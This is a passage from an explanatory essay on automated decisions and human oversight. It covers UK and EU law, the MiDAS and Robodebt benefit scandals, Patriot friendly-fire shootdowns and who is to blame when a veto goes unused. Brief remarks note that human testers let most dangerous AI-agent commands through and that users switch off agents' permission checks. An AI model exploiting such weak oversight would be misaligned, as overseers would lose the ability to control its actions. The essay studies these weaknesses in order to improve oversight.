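Until this year the UK had essentially the same rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

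An organisation may now take most significant decisions by computer alone. The main restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. These require either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. For every significant automated decision based on personal data, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

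The UK's rule on notice is arguably stricter than the EU's. Under the EU's GDPR, people can get an explanation of their own case by asking, as CK did in Austria, which resembles notice on request. The UK's Article 22C requires an organisation to give each person information about the decisions it has taken about them, which is closer to after-the-fact notice.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance in March 2026 on the safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. When the organisation delivers the decision, it should also explain how to challenge it.

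The guidance separates human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes after it at the affected person's request. If the involvement is meaningful, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Intervention is a remedy under those rules. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, must see the data the system used, and must consider whatever the person adds. Random spot checks do not count as intervention because the affected person doesn't request them. An organisation that audits a sample must still review the case of any affected person who asks.

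The Act defines a solely automated decision as one taken without "meaningful human involvement". An announcement that nobody reads would presumably not count as such involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A veto window provides that opportunity even if nobody is watching the screen, so a level 6 system used by the intelligence services could fall outside the rules. For everyone else, ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

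Police and other law enforcement bodies have a different kind of exemption. They can leave a person uninformed of a decision where telling them would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Review by a second official replaces the person's chance to object. This may be unavoidable when the person is a suspect, but it means the reviewer never hears the suspect's explanation.

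All these safeguards apply after the decision. Articles 22A to 22D do not give people time to object before a decision takes effect, or suspend it during a review. The ICO expects organisations to act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month, with up to two more months for complex cases. If a bank took the whole month to review a wrongly blocked rent payment, the customer would get an answer long after the twelve days of mounting trouble with the landlord.

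### Whether the EU is changing its rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments that are now law. AK Europa objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also seem to have been reluctant. The Council's first compromise text appeared to remove the changes to the Article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

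The Council of the EU's draft of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept a narrower change. A recital, or explanatory passage, would clarify that a company can rely on the exception for automated decisions "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision instead. This concession matters because a person could decide almost any loan application, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave lenders little room to automate refusals.

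The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely preserved an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). On 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported that talks could begin only once Parliament had adopted its own position (*Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The EU has therefore not changed Article 22, and the ban with exceptions still applies.

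### Notices from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closest to making after-the-fact notice a legal requirement. When a hosting service such as a social network removes a post, makes it less visible, stops a user's payments or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins. The statement must give the facts, the law or contract term the service relied on, how the user can seek redress, and whether the service used automated tools to find the content or make the decision.

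Article 20 then gives users at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system, though small companies are exempt. The platform may remove a post by computer alone, but it may not decide the complaint that way, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which cannot bind the platform.

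The duty to send reasons does not cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam. This exception makes sense because the reasons could help spammers improve their methods. But if the system mistakes an honest seller for a spammer, it may remove her listings without sending the notice that would have revealed the mistake.

People who earn a living through a platform may have stronger protection. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, notes that the EU's Platform Work Directive adds human oversight and human review for people such as delivery riders. Article 10 of the Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. By contrast, a platform can close a customer's account automatically and give its reasons at that moment. The difference is reasonable because a rider whose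 complaint takes two weeks to succeed loses two weeks' income.

| Rule | When a computer may decide alone | When the affected person hears of it | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person consents | General information beforehand, an explanation on request | Human intervention and a chance to contest, at least under a contract or consent |
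| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually, with limits for sensitive data | After the decision, with information about the person's own case | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Digital Services Act | When it restricts a user's content or account | By the time the restriction begins | A free complaint that a computer alone cannot decide |

### Ten days to deny fraud

Rights like these depend on a notice reaching someone who can understand and answer it. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for benefit fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case that claimants brought against the companies and officials involved. The system could spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month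 period, so someone who lost a job after the first month might appear to have hidden income in the other two.

The claimant then received a questionnaire asking, in effect, whether he had deliberately given false information. If he did not respond within ten days, the system found him guilty of fraud. The agency sent many of these questionnaires to old addresses or online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The finding came with little explanation, and claimants had thirty days to appeal. After that, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

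The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015 and later reviewed the cases. Its results, published in 2017, cover almost two years.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that was wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,000 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 10,000 |

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But at 44%, it was still far too high for accusations of fraud. This supports the ICO's insistence that human involvement be more than a token, because under a rule that only required a person somewhere in the process, those 10,000 wrong findings would have counted as human decisions.

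Even people who challenged the decisions waited years for a remedy. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and that October the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars. Some claimants had lost their tax refunds seven years earlier.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a similar flaw on a larger scale. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while employers reported annual earnings to the tax office. When the two did not match, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and use the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

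Suppose a woman is unemployed for half the year and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job and earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, or 26,000 dollars. Averaging spreads this over the year as 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system therefore treats 13,000 dollars as income she concealed while on benefits, and calculates a debt. The method is accurate only for people whose pay never changes, and the pay of people who move in and out of work usually does.

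Government staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year, often asking employers for the missing details. At its height the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the evidence. The letters asked them to go online and confirm or correct their annual income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints in 2017, found that the early letters did not include the phone number of the team handling the cases, or make clear that the system would average the income of anyone who did not reply. Even people who replied could have their income averaged if they confirmed the annual figure, which was often right, without entering each fortnight's pay.

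People often needed payslips from several years earlier to object successfully, although the benefits agency had once advised keeping them for only six months. Some didn't know they had anything to object to. Letters to Deanna Amato went to an old address, so she learned of a debt of about 2,750 dollars only when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, the agency obtained her actual pay records and worked out that she had owed 1.48 dollars. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful.

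In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Individual objections had exposed the flaw long before. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite the ruling. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the ruling.

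In both countries, the affected person had something like a veto, because the system issued a notice of its finding and acted on it unless the person stopped it in time. But a supervisor is trained and paid to check such notices. The people affected had to find out that checking was up to them, then prove a negative with documents they might no longer have.

The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt at all. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and dividing by 26 is a fixed rule written by a person. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so it would be more useful for simple but harmful systems.

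### Letting decisions stand until someone objects

There is a good case for letting automated decisions take effect and correcting those that people challenge. If most decisions are right, checking every one beforehand delays everybody for the sake of a few. The affected person also often has information that neither the system nor its supervisor has, such as that she changed jobs in January. Objections let reviewers spend their limited time on cases where someone has reason to think there is a mistake. Some decisions also can't wait. If a platform left a video inciting violence online until its owner had replied, the video would have time to spread.

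An absence of objections is very poor evidence that the decisions are right. Suppose a benefits agency sends 10,000 demands for repayment and 2,000 are wrong. If a quarter of the people wronged object, and 80% of those succeed, the agency corrects 400 demands and leaves 1,600 wrong ones in force. It might then report that it reversed only 4% of its decisions, although 20% were wrong. The people who fail to object are also unlikely to be a random sample. Illness, a change of address or difficulty with official letters makes it harder to object, and can also be part of the reason someone needed benefits.

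The rules should give a lot of weight to how a delay would affect each side. Waiting three months to collect a debt of 2,000 dollars costs a government about 25 dollars at 5% interest, but taking that money from someone who does not owe it may leave her unable to pay rent. For debts and penalties, it is better to suspend the demand when the person objects and not to treat silence as an admission, especially when nobody has confirmed that the notice arrived. The agency should also have to produce evidence of the debt before the recipient has to disprove it. Acting first is easier to justify for violent videos and suspected payment fraud, but then the review has to be quick.

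The ICO's draft guidance also advises organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. If Australia's benefits agency had treated Carney's ruling as a sign of such a fault, it could have searched for every debt based on averaging, including those of people who had never replied.

The bank has an easier task, because the customer usually knows whether she ordered the payment. It could message her in its app as soon as the system blocks the 900 euros, and release the money within minutes if she confirms the payment. A thief who has taken over her phone could also confirm it, so the analyst would still need to call about the largest or strangest payments. For other payments, a question she can answer in ten seconds would protect her better than a right to a review within a month.

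## Who is responsible when nobody objects

Suppose the bank wrongly blocks a customer's rent payment. The analyst had ten minutes to veto the block and did nothing, and her manager concludes that the mistake is hers. The manager's argument has three premises:

1. She could have stopped the block.
2. She knew, or should have known, that it was wrong.
3. She did not stop it.

The argument also assumes that the analyst had a duty to stop wrong blocks, which normally comes with her job. A colleague who happened to glance at her screen could have spoken up too, but hardly anyone would hold him responsible.

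When all the premises are true, the argument is sound. If she saw that the customer had confirmed the payment by telephone, and let the window run out because she wanted her lunch, never pressing a button does not excuse her, just as doing nothing does not excuse a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown. But an ordinary log is evidence only for the third premise, and the first two can be false without the log showing it.

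### Testing the premises

With a veto window of two seconds and a working button, the analyst could in one sense have stopped the block. But she needs about two minutes to review a case, so she could not have found that this block was wrong and vetoed it for that reason. She could only have vetoed every block without review, which would also have released every real fraud, and nobody has a duty to do that. The second premise also fails, since she had no time to learn anything. She may still be at fault for something earlier. If she knew for months that the window was useless and told nobody, she should have reported it, though whoever set the window is more to blame.

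When twenty ten-minute windows are open at once, she can stop any one of the blocks but has time to check only five. Suppose four of the twenty are wrong and nothing marks them out. If she works steadily, she will check one of the four on average, and the other three will take effect. If she spends the ten minutes on her phone, she has neglected her job, but her neglect explains only about one of the four wrong blocks. She would be more to blame if the screen had flagged a block as doubtful and she had left it until last.

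She might instead have a single case and plenty of time, but receive an announcement that omits the decisive fact, the customer's telephone confirmation. The announcement states that the payee's account is six days old. She reads it carefully and lets the block go ahead. The first and third premises hold, but she did not know the block was wrong. Whether she should have known depends on what she could reasonably have checked. If the call records are one click away and her training tells her to look, she was careless. If another department keeps them, whoever decided what an announcement contains is to blame.

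The third premise can mislead too, since an objection made within the displayed time may still reach the payment system too late.

### When silence counts as consent

Being responsible for the block is different from agreeing to it, though the manager might also claim that the analyst agreed by staying silent. A night guard who falls asleep may be responsible for a burglary without having agreed to it.

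Philosophers have argued about silent agreement mainly when writing about the state. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), accepted that silence can express consent but set conditions that residence alone does not meet. In his example, a chairman tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. The table paraphrases Simmons's five conditions and adds ways a veto arrangement can fail them.

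| Condition for silence to count as consent | How a veto can fail it |
|---|---|
| The person is aware of what is happening and knows that her consent is in question | The analyst is in a meeting, or takes the announcement for a routine message |
| She has a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and knows how to object | The window lasts two seconds, or twenty windows run at once |
| She knows when the period ends | The screen shows no deadline, or a false one |
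| Objecting is reasonably easy | A veto requires a long form, while silence requires nothing |
| Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her | Analysts who veto often lose their jobs |

The first three conditions exclude silence due to ignorance, and the last two exclude silence due to pressure. The original wording of level 6, with its "plenty of time", nearly meets Simmons's second condition, but the later wording does not.

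An announcement that the analyst has opened, with ten minutes on a visible clock and a one-click veto, can meet all five conditions. An announcement she never opened fails the first. If she opened only five in a batch of twenty blocks, her silence about the other fifteen does not express approval. The bank could write into her contract that every expired window counts as her approval. This might settle who answers to the bank for errors, but she still would not have considered the cases she never saw.

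Simmons was writing about citizens, who have no duty to comment on what the state does, whereas the bank pays its analyst to speak up. Her silence can therefore be negligent when a citizen's would not be, but that does not make it consent. Even if she fully consented, she would do so on the bank's behalf, and the customer whose rent is late would still not have agreed to anything.

### The moral crumple zone

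After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation rather than the human.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but had kept the reactor running.

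In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a startled pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only one left to blame. A veto window can have the same effect. If the specification requires the system to give the supervisor ten seconds to object, and it does, any error that gets through looks like the supervisor's.

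Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian. The car was a Volvo, and its own safety features would probably have stopped it, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police had concluded that she was streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame, but her lapse does not explain why the Volvo's safety features were off.

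Elish accepts that the operators in these cases made mistakes, and even writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She objects to explanations that consider only the operators. Naming one responsible person in advance can give that person a reason to take care, but this helps only where care can change the result. Making an analyst answerable for two-second veto windows mostly gives her a reason to leave the job.

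Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her evidence cannot show how often the wrong people are blamed. She also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. By the time the story broke, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had also had no way to see that anything was wrong. A veto takes away that last defence, because it creates a recorded moment when somebody could, in principle, have stepped in. A supervisor with a useless veto may therefore be easier to blame than one with no veto.

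### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system can run under either approval or veto. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

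On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault unknown to the aircrew. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the target as its path changed.

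This was less clearly an unused veto than some accounts suggest. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, and Hawley implies the same when he writes that they could "remain" in it afterwards. But the Ministry of Defence's summary does not name the mode and states that the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like approval. The summary calls the battery "autonomous" only in the sense that it lacked direct contact with its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the US.

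The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire, the crew's training and aircraft route planning. The minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the military disciplined nobody.

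After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, which added a makeshift approval step to a veto system. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare for a shot and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

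News reports differ slightly on how US Central Command's summary described that order. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story from the time, quotes the summary as stating that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. It also reports the pilot's father as saying that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. Neither report gives an official figure for how long the operators had.

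An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, holding that the available evidence was sufficient for him to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command told the Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army may never have issued the reprimand. The board's reasoning follows the three premises exactly, but the first two are very doubtful if the father's estimate is about right. It might be fairer to criticize the director for giving an order without knowing the batteries' mode, but he had not designed the system in which an order to "get ready" amounted to an order to "fire".

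Blaming someone for not objecting is more plausible when they had longer to object. In December 2024, a US warship shot down one of the Navy's own jets. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators found an officer had given no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Since he had time to act, a dispute about his responsibility would be about what he knew.

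In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the Patriot crews' errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley also quotes the Army board's verdict that the system was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Tests had shown for years that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not include these warnings and taught operators to trust the system.

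The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Misclassifying one flight in 20,500 was therefore enough to make two of the eleven engagements attacks on friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator control. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also recommended this and advised against automatic operation.

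Requiring approval also had a drawback. After the second accident, the Air Force required its own authorization for every Patriot shot, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. No more missiles came, but Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed the Patriot from the war.

On the whole, the official inquiries did not treat the crews as a moral crumple zone, apart from the recommended reprimand. It may have helped that the investigators took a long time and could examine the training and the software as well as the last minute before launch.

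### Control that begins before the action

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Supporters of such control want to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to watch each action.

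Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results until someone gave it a photograph of a husky in the snow. The bank's system may likewise be right about most new payees, but if a customer's confirmation doesn't affect its decision, it fails to track a good reason for releasing the money.

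The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, which leaves a gap in responsibility. A bank has the same gap if its programmers know that the system misjudges customers who have changed their names, while the head of the fraud department accepts responsibility but doesn't know about the problem.

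Tracing also explains how a person can be responsible for an outcome she could no longer prevent. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. The analyst should therefore ask how many announcements she will get and how long each window lasts, and the bank should be able to tell her.

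Mark Roorda, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, argues that careful planning before deployment can give people enough control over autonomous weapons. Some critics of these weapons insist instead that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the action in time, but doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough yet. On this view, a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, and limits that an informed person sets in advance may provide more control than a veto nobody has time to use.

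The account does not specify whose reasons a system must track or how reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the setting, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A fraud system that cut the bank's losses as the bank intended, however much it harmed customers, might meet both conditions. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying who is responsible than for judging whether an arrangement is fair.

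### When oversight excuses a faulty system

Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring a human overseer can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. The policies then legitimize faulty systems, because having an overseer leads officials to adopt systems they would not otherwise have dared to use. When a system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

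Hawley's experience with the Patriot fits this argument, although it comes from the military. Autonomous weapons had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody clearly defined. Hawley found that officials would declare it met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

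Green would first require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. The students in Reynolds's experiment corrected most of a program's mistakes, but Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Results this different support Green's demand for evidence about the particular arrangement, since nobody could have guessed from a description of the overseer's job how well people would do it.

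A more serious objection is that proof takes time and money, and staff who make decisions without an algorithm have rarely had to pass a comparable test. An agency that waits two years for evidence may keep using a worse method in the meantime. Asking for more evidence where an error does more harm would make sense. Green's public review would also be hard to apply to a private bank, where a regulator or the board would have to take the public's place.

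### Responsibility at the bank

As the level rises from 5 to 8, responsibility for individual blocks shifts from the bank's analyst to the people who chose the arrangement. These might be the head of fraud, who chose the default; the product manager, who set the window; and the operations director, who decided how many analysts to hire.

| Level | What the analyst answers for | What those who chose the arrangement answer for | What record it leaves |
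|---|---|---|---|
| 5, approval | Each block she approves, if she had the facts and the time | Giving her both, and the frauds that go through while requests wait | Her "yes" or "no", but no sign of whether she read the case |
| 6, veto | Blocks she could have judged in time, and neglect of the screen | The window, the workload, and blocks that take effect unread | An announcement, followed by a veto or by nothing |
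| 7, after-the-fact notice | Correcting the errors she can find and undo | The blocks themselves, and the harm done before anyone can correct them | A report of every block, and any correction |
| 8, notice on request | The checks she has agreed to make | The blocks themselves, and the harm that lasts because nobody asks | A log entry, with no trace of a person unless someone opens it |

The record at level 6 is the most misleading, because a missing veto can have many causes. Suppose the system announces 100 wrong blocks in a month, and the analyst has time to open 25 of them. In two of those cases the veto window closes before she finishes reading, and in five others the announcement lacks the decisive fact. She can properly judge the other 18, and vetoes 15. The log then shows 85 wrong blocks that she did not veto. Of these, 75 are due to staffing, five to the design of the announcement,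 two to the window and three to her.

An approval record can overstate how much a person decided. If a bank's reviewer clicks "yes" 300 times an hour, the record shows 300 decisions under her name, but she had only twelve seconds for each. The bank has a stronger case against her at level 5, where she approved each decision, than at level 6, where she only failed to object, but the bank also set the pace at which she worked.

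One person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If the analyst knowingly lets a wrong block through, she is responsible despite the short staffing, and so is whoever left the work short-staffed. The same person can also hold both roles, as when a programmer turns off her own AI agent's permission checks. She is then both the supervisor and the person who chose the arrangement, at least where the risk is to her own files. Even then, the agent's developer chose the default and designed the warnings. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight of agents should be a joint effort but falls almost entirely on users. They want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate supervisors and teach them to recognize fatigue.

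To tell the causes of its errors apart, the bank would have to record whether and when the analyst opened each announcement, what facts it showed, how many other veto windows were open, and when any veto reached the payment system. The bank could easily end up using this log to police the analyst, so it should record the decisions made above her just as carefully. That record would include who set the veto window at ten minutes, what workload they expected, what share of planted errors analysts caught in tests, and who had warned that the arrangement would not work.

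The Army had part of such a record, more or less by accident. In 1992, after failing to persuade Patriot developers to be cautious about automatic mode, Hawley set out his concerns in an unpublished paper. Twelve years later he saw a copy on the desk of one of the investigators, who told him it had "predicted everything that happened".
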